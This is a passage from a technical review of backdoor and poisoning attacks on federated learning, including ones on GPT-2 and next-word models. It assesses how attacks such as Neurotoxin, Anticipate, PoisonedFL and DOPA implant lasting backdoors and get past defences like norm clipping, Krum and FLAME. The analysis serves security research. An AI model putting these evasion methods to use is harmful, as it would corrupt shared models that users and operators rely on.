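| Chameleon, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 | 150 rounds, attacker in each | 1 of 10 in the cohort | 661 |
| FCBA, three image tasks | 100 | 10 | 14 scaled updates, one per attacker | 14% of the pool | at least 120 |
| SDBA, recurrent network | 8,000 | 10 | 100 rounds, attacker in each | 1 of 10 in the cohort | 107 |
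| SDBA, GPT-2 | 8,000 | 10 | 30 rounds, attacker in each | 1 of 10 in the cohort | 561 |
| EDBA, CIFAR-10 with FLAME | 200 | 10 | 400 rounds | not stated | more than 1,000 |
| STAIN-FL, video | 4 | 4 | about 31 rounds, attacker in some | 1 of 4 | 20 or fewer |

In some of these experiments, a large client pool makes little difference because the researchers placed the attacker in the cohort instead of letting the server draw it. If the server drew clients at random, the attacker in the worked case would practically never be selected for 30 rounds in a row, and neither would an attacker controlling 0.1% of the pool.

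The attackers also had much more total influence than in the worked case. In Neurotoxin's 40-round test, the malicious client supplied a tenth of the average in each round. Its shares add up to 4, as if it had determined the whole average in four rounds. The total in the worked case is only 0.2 over 2,000 rounds. The total is 1.5 in the Neurotoxin test with larger cohorts, where the attacker supplied all of it within 150 rounds, and 23 in the main Chameleon test.

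Choe and colleagues used a much shorter window in one test, which trained a question-answering model called T5 with 100 clients. The attacker took part in only five rounds, for a total of 0.5, and SDBA's backdoor still lasted longer than Neurotoxin's. Five consecutive appearances are still very unlikely in the worked case. They become likely if the attacker controls 0.1% of the pool, but Shejwalkar and colleagues consider that share practical only for data poisoning, whereas SDBA requires control over the update itself.

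### What carries over to scattered appearances

The best reason to take these attacks seriously is that their backdoors fade more slowly during the rounds an attacker misses. If a Neurotoxin backdoor with a lifespan of 67 rounds were already in place, the attacker in the worked case would have an 87% chance of being sampled again before it faded. With an ordinary lifespan of 11 rounds, the chance would be 28%. But a single clipped update among 300 might do little to refresh the backdoor, and the attacker would first have to implant it.

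Slower erosion also helps an attacker build up a backdoor over occasional appearances, though probably not enough. If each appearance adds one unit of progress and honest training removes 1% per round, an attacker present in 3% of rounds averages about three units. That is ten times the average when honest training removes 10%, but far below the 40 units that would correspond to Neurotoxin's shortest attack window. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Neurotoxin may fail where an ordinary attack can't implant a backdoor for even one round. Dao and colleagues found a backdoor accuracy of zero in the CIFAR-10 test with a single malicious round and norm clipping, and a method that learns more slowly is unlikely to do better.

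Neurotoxin gives some direct evidence about gaps between attacks, from a test with an attacker in every second round. Its backdoor lasted 51 rounds in that test, compared with 70 after attacks in 40 consecutive rounds. The ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell by a larger share, from 17 rounds to 11. This suggests that Neurotoxin keeps more of its progress between attacks, but the gaps were only one round long.

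A phone that the server rarely selects would also have trouble estimating which weights change little, because it would rarely see the models from two consecutive rounds. An attacker with many phones could compare the models it receives each time one of them is selected, about 34 rounds apart in the worked case. This might work just as well if the same weights keep changing the most throughout training.

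FCBA resembles a large phone system in that each malicious client sends only one update. In the worked case, malicious phones would take about 470 rounds on average to appear 14 times, and nearly all of those appearances would come from different phones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the attack ran from round 314 to round 340, which would fit one appearance every second round. The attack also relied on multiplying updates by up to 100, which norm clipping would undo. Liu and colleagues found that lower clipping limits reduced the lasting backdoor accuracy.

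EDBA's tests on text provide the most relevant result for scattered appearances. One malicious client took part in every tenth round of the first 100, while the model learned to rate restaurant and shop reviews. Backdoor accuracy approached 100% after only a few malicious updates and remained high after the client left. This attacker appeared about three times as often as the one in the worked case, and its update made up a tenth of the average instead of 1/300. All clients had similar data, and the test had no defence. Repeating it with clipping and a cohort of several hundred would show more clearly whether rare appearances are enough.

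Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon with attackers drawn at random. The success of both attacks depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. When their data differed, clients running Neurotoxin chose different weights to avoid. Together, they changed more of the model, including weights that honest clients also used, so honest training erased the backdoor more easily. An attacker who fully controls the phones could give them all the same data, but one who relies on the owners' text could not.

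This was only a partial replication. The attackers made up a tenth of the clients and were present in about two thirds of rounds, so long gaps between their appearances were rare. The test also left little room for improvement, because an ordinary fixed pattern already lasted 263 of the 300 clean rounds.

In Lachnit and Karame's study of training settings, the Chameleon and FCBA backdoors both lasted more than 200 rounds under the original settings but had a lifespan of zero under the recommended ones. Long lifespans are therefore reproducible, at least when a tenth of the clients are malicious, but they depend on settings that the operator controls.

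## Experiments with attacks planned across rounds

Neurotoxin and similar attacks protect a backdoor by keeping it out of the weights that honest clients change most. Other attacks deal more directly with the rounds the attacker misses. The attacker can simulate the honest training that will follow its update, keep its updates pointing in the same direction so that they add up over many rounds, or divide a trigger among several clients. In some tests of these attacks, the attacker missed most rounds, which was true of few Neurotoxin experiments.

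### Simulating the honest rounds ahead

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) introduces a backdoor attack called Anticipate, in which the attacker looks for an update that will still work after honest clients have trained the resulting model for several rounds. An ordinary backdoor attacker looks for the update that works best on the current model.

Suppose the server draws the attacker, who returns a model with weights $w_{\text{mal}}$. The server averages it with the models $w^{(2)}, \dots, w^{(n)}$ from the other clients in the cohort:

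$$w_1 = \frac{1}{n}\left(w_{\text{mal}} + \sum_{j=2}^{n} w^{(j)}\right)$$

Another k − 1 rounds of honest training then turn $w_1$ into $w_2$, $w_3$ and so on up to $w_k$. The attacker chooses $w_{\text{mal}}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[L_{\text{backdoor}}(w_i) + L_{\text{clean}}(w_i)\right]$$

The first term is the model's error on the attacker's chosen inputs, and the second is its error on ordinary data. Each later model depends on $w_{\text{mal}}$ through ordinary training steps, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to $w_{\text{mal}}$ would affect all k models and use this to improve $w_{\text{mal}}$ gradually.

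The choice of k, the number of rounds an attacker plans ahead, can change which weight the attacker pushes. Suppose there are two options. Pushing the first weight gives the backdoor a strength of 2, but honest training halves this every round. Pushing the second gives a strength of 1, which fades by 5% per round. Over three rounds, the strengths add up to 3.5 for the first weight and 2.9 for the second, so an attacker who plans three rounds ahead picks the first. Over nine rounds, the totals are 4.0 and 7.4, so an attacker who plans nine rounds ahead picks the second.

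The attacker knows the current model, the learning rate and the number of training steps, because every selected client needs them. It doesn't know the honest clients' data, so it simulates those clients using random batches of its own clean data, and it can simulate fewer clients than the real cohort contains. The attack still worked well when the attacker had only 100 images and each honest client had 500, but random noise was not an adequate substitute for real images. The attack also weakened as the clients' data differed more from one another.

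Wen and colleagues tested Anticipate with norm clipping and ten clients per round. The attacker controlled one client during 50 or 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500, and training continued until round 2,000. The table gives backdoor accuracy averaged over the rounds after the attacker's last update.

| Task | Pool | Malicious rounds | Ordinary attack | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
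| CIFAR-10, data split unevenly | 100 | 100 | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, data split evenly | 100 | 100 | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Next word, Reddit | 2,000 | 50 | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,000 | 100 | 26.9% | 29.9% |

On the uneven CIFAR-10 split, planning ahead helped much more when the attacker took part in scattered rounds than in consecutive ones. Anticipate beat the ordinary attack by 26 percentage points with scattered rounds and by four with consecutive rounds. On the tweets, the pattern was reversed, and Anticipate led by three points with scattered rounds and nine with consecutive ones.

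Wen and colleagues also tried Neurotoxin with an attacker who appears only in scattered rounds. A randomly drawn attacker rarely has the previous round's update, so they used the attacker's own data to estimate which weights to avoid. The backdoor lasted longer than an ordinary one but took hold slowly, and Anticipate did better overall. Combining the two methods slowed Anticipate down and brought no clear benefit.

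In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker took part every five rounds on average and planned nine rounds ahead, so the simulation usually covered the whole gap. Wen and colleagues tried simulating from 3 to 11 rounds. Longer simulations implanted the backdoor faster, but nine rounds gave the highest accuracy at the end of training. In the worked example of a large phone system (cohorts of 300 from a pool of 10 million, 0.01% of them compromised), the attacker takes part every 34 rounds on average. Simulating that many rounds would take far more memory and computation, and errors in the attacker's guesses would presumably build up.

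Planning ahead also does little to reduce dilution. With 100 malicious rounds, the attack worked in cohorts of fewer than 20 clients but needed more rounds in larger ones. The largest cohort tested had 30 clients, a tenth as many as in the worked case.

Anticipate was designed to withstand clipping but no other defence. Krum, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each weight, all worked well against it but noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. The trimmed mean reduced accuracy less, but only shortened the time the backdoor lasted.

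### Pushing the model in one direction

Untargeted attackers can undo their own work if their updates push the model in different directions in different rounds. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured the share of weights for which a malicious update reversed direction from one round to the next. They used handwritten digits and a server that applied the trimmed mean. If the directions were random, this share would be 50%.

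One earlier attack tries to push the model away from where honest clients are moving it. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of the attack's directions reversed per round, and the model made many errors. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered. This timing is consistent with reversals weakening the attack, but other explanations are possible because honest training also changes as a model converges.

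Suppose each malicious update moves a single weight by 1. Updates of +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 and +1 cancel out and leave the weight where it started, while six updates of +1 move it by 6. When the directions are random, the distance from the starting point typically grows with the square root of the number of updates, so 100 updates leave the weight about 10 away, compared with 100 away if they all go in the same direction.

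This leaves out honest training, which pulls the weight back between the attacker's appearances. If honest training removes a share e of the displacement per round and the attacker returns every g rounds, the displacement just after each appearance settles at

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-e)^g}$$

for updates in one direction. For random directions, its typical size is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(1-e)^{2g}}}$$

The table compares an attacker who is present in every round with one who returns every 34 rounds, as in the worked case.

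| Removed per round | Every round, one direction | Every round, random directions | Every 34 rounds, one direction | Every 34 rounds, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.3 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

If honest training removes 10% of what remains of a malicious update each round, the rarely present attacker gains almost nothing from keeping one direction, because little of each update is left when the next one arrives. At 1% per round, keeping one direction more than doubles this attacker's effect, but an attacker who is present in every round still has nearly 30 times as much effect.

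PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie and colleagues propose, randomly chooses at the start whether to push each weight up or down, and keeps those directions throughout. Moving a model far enough in a random direction ruins it, so the attacker needs no knowledge of honest clients' data. The attacker uses the latest change to the shared model to estimate how much honest clients are changing each weight, and sizes its own changes in similar proportions. It sets the length of its update to c times the distance the model has just moved, with c starting at 8.

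The attacker then checks whether a defence is removing its updates. It compares the model with a version from about 50 rounds before and counts how many weights have moved in the chosen direction. If the number is no higher than chance would explain, the attacker reduces c by 30%, but never below 0.5. The check is so sensitive that, in a model with a million weights, a match on 50.12% of them would count as success at the attack's 1% significance level.

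The main tests had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server drew 10% of them per round. Xie and colleagues give the proportion of fake clients as 20% of the number of genuine ones, which is 17% of the whole pool. In a pool of 10 million devices, 17% would be almost 1.7 million fake clients. On handwritten digits with norm clipping, PoisonedFL raised the error rate from 2.3% to 90.3%, about as bad as guessing, while the best of seven earlier attacks reached 31.0%. PoisonedFL had the smallest effect on shopping records protected by FLAME, where the error rate rose from 12.3% to 28.1%.

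The attack was weaker with fewer fake clients. On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the genuine ones were enough to break all the defences except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Xie and colleagues also varied the share of clients that the server draws per round, from 1% to 100%, on pictures of clothing. This had almost no effect, as one would expect if the attack's strength depends on the attacker's average share of the updates. But the test did not include long periods without fake clients, because even when the server drew only 1% of the clients, or about 14, at least one fake client would be present in about 92% of rounds.

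If the server clips every update to a length of τ and applies the plain average, the 240 fake clients together can move the model by up to 1,000τ over the 6,000 rounds of the digit test. In the worked case, the limit was 0.2τ over 2,000 rounds, and an attacker with so little influence is unlikely to ruin a model just by sending consistent updates.

The outcome is less certain for an attacker who controls 0.1% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested that share over 5,000 rounds and found that accuracy fell by less than five points under clipping. But they used earlier attacks, whose updates from different rounds may have partly cancelled each other out. An attacker who always pushed in the same direction could move the model by up to 5τ in that time. Xie and colleagues did not test such a small share.

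### A single client among a hundred

In *DOPA*, a single malicious client plans for the differences between honest clients. To simulate honest clients, it trains three copies of the current model on different parts of its own data with different learning rates. It then adjusts its trigger, a 5-by-5-pixel square, until all three copies misclassify images that carry it, taking larger steps when similar changes to the trigger work for all three. Finally, it trains on images with the trigger and sends the resulting update.

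With 100 clients in the pool, the malicious client would take part five times on average during the 50-round attack. The main results average backdoor accuracy over the ten rounds right after the attack, which is too short a period to show much about persistence. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Plain averaging | Clipping at 1.0 | Clipping at 0.1 | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
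| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.6% | 42.8% |

Neurotoxin failed completely with one client, which supports the earlier doubt that a method designed for durability could implant a backdoor in a few appearances. The two attacks that succeeded both optimise their triggers, so part of their success may not depend on poisoning. When *DOPA* tested its finished trigger on a clean model, the trigger worked on 50.4% of the images. In some runs with Krum, the server rejected every malicious update and the trigger still worked on 40% to 50% of the images.

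The malicious updates may therefore not have contributed to the result under Krum, but they seem to account for the rise from about 50% to 100% under plain averaging. The effect also depends on the task. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the attack reached only 0.9% under Krum.

A separate test followed the model for 2,000 rounds. Backdoor accuracy stayed close to 100% under FoolsGold and under RFA, which replaces the average with a geometric median. Under the trimmed mean, the backdoor remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds. These figures are hard to compare with other backdoor lifespans, because if a trigger already fools a clean model on half of the images, its accuracy may never fall below the usual threshold of 50%.

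All the experiments used one random seed. The malicious client would be sampled between two and nine times in about 94% of such runs, so other seeds might produce different results. Each time it was sampled, its update made up about a tenth of the average, compared with 1/300 in the worked case. Repeating the test with cohorts of 300, and measuring the same trigger on an unattacked model each time, would show how much the rare malicious updates add.

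### Splitting a trigger between clients

An attacker who controls several clients can give each of them a different part of a trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a pattern of four small bars among four malicious clients. Each client trained on images with only its own bar, and the researchers then tested the model on images with all four. They described this attack as stronger and longer-lasting than the usual attack with a complete trigger.

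The split-trigger experiments mostly fixed when malicious clients took part, rather than leaving it to random sampling. In one version, all four malicious clients joined six honest ones in every round. In the other, each malicious client sent a single update scaled up 100 times, and on handwritten digits the four updates arrived two rounds apart. The split trigger still worked on 89% of those digits 50 rounds later, compared with 21% for a complete trigger. But the complete trigger was planted by one attacker with a single update, compared with four updates for the split trigger.

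Dao and colleagues found that a split trigger can do worse than a complete one on CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters when the server draws clients at random. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* reports that a split trigger failed on Tiny-ImageNet under random selection, even without a defence. Random selection also put far fewer malicious clients in each round than the original set-up did, so the failure may not be due to the randomness alone.

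To separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of having more attackers, Lian and colleagues compared one attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers who each had the complete trigger, and four attackers who each had one part of it. They ran 875 training runs in total. In the main tests, the server drew ten of 100 clients at random each round, and the attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 clean rounds.

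Adding attackers always helped the attack, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the task and the number of attackers. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed backdoor accuracy by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions had the same tuning.

Lian and colleagues also repeated the version with scaled-up updates. After 100 clean rounds, four attackers who each used one part of the trigger kept 8.5 points more backdoor accuracy than one attacker who sent one update. Four attackers who each used the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more than that single attacker, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of that group. The original advantage therefore came mainly from sending four updates.

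Splitting the trigger did help when the parts were far apart. With the bars in the four corners of the image, the split trigger beat the complete one by 16.6 points after 100 clean rounds in one CIFAR-10 network. With the bars close together, it trailed by 9.6 points. Lian and colleagues added the corner test after seeing their main results and treat it as exploratory.

In these tests, random sampling almost never put all the parts of the trigger in the same round. With four malicious clients among 100, at least one would be present in 35% of rounds, but all four in only about one round in 19,000. Yet on CIFAR-10 the split trigger worked nearly as well as the complete one by the end of the attack, so the parts do not have to arrive in the same round. The model tends to learn each part as a separate trigger. The best single part typically succeeded 86% as often as the whole pattern, compared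 with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger.

On small networks for digits and clothing, the split trigger often failed when malicious clients made two passes over their data, but usually succeeded with four or six. Dao and colleagues also used a small network, for handwritten characters, and their split trigger reached only 0.2%. They attribute this to the lack of synchronised participation, but too little local training may also have contributed.

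The attack may still work if sampling draws only some of the parts, because a part that the model has learned can activate the backdoor by itself. Lian and colleagues did not test this case separately, since each malicious client would take part about 20 times during the attack. In the worked case, with the four parts divided equally among the attacker's 1,000 phones, each part would appear once every 135 rounds on average, compared with once every 34 rounds for a complete trigger. It would take about 280 rounds for all four parts to appear at least once.

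Giving clients overlapping parts of the trigger reduces the problem. When each client had two of the four bars, so that any three clients covered the pattern, the backdoor kept 10 to 14 points more accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 clean rounds than with separate parts. Giving every client the complete trigger is simpler and worked about as well.

### Missing models, changing phones and small shares

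Most of these attacks need no information from the rounds the attacker misses. Anticipate and DOPA start from the model that the server sends to a selected client, and a client that holds part of a trigger needs only that part. PoisonedFL is the exception because it uses the difference between two consecutive models. With 240 fake clients in the pool, some receive the model in practically every round, but the attacker in the worked case receives it only once every 34 rounds.

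PoisonedFL might work against clipping without recent global models. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that an extremely large update did about as much damage under clipping as a carefully sized one, because clipping shortens an update but keeps its direction. But an attacker that sent extremely large updates would be much less able to get past filters such as Multi-Krum, which reject whole updates.

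The attacker's clients also have to follow the same plan even though the server draws them at different times. In the worked case, about 97% of malicious updates come from phones the server has not used before. The attacker can build the direction for PoisonedFL, the parts of a split trigger or the chosen inputs for Anticipate into the malicious software in advance. DOPA's single client can keep its trigger from one appearance to the next, but a new phone would have to receive it from an earlier one. Dao and colleagues criticise A3FL and IBA for needing such coordination, but compromised phones are online, so sharing a small image should not be difficult.

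The share of malicious clients in the tests is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. The next table gives the smallest share tested for each attack and the percentage of rounds that would include an attacker during the attack.

| Attack | Smallest malicious share | Rounds with an attacker | Weight of one malicious update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate, CIFAR-10 with cohorts of 30 | 0.7% of updates | 20% | 1/30 |
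| PoisonedFL, CIFAR-10 | 1% of clients | 72% | about 1/120 |
| DOPA | 1% of clients | 10% | about 1/10 |
| Split trigger, Lian and colleagues | 4% of clients | 35% | 1/10 |
| Worked case | 0.01% of clients | 3% | 1/300 |
| Worked case with more compromised phones | 0.1% of clients | 26% | 1/300 |

The attackers in the Anticipate and DOPA tests were absent about as often as an attacker controlling 0.01% to 0.1% of a large phone pool would be, so the gaps between their appearances were fairly realistic. But each of their updates had at least 10 times the weight of an update in a cohort of 300, and more than 200 times the weight of one in Gboard's cohorts of 6,500.
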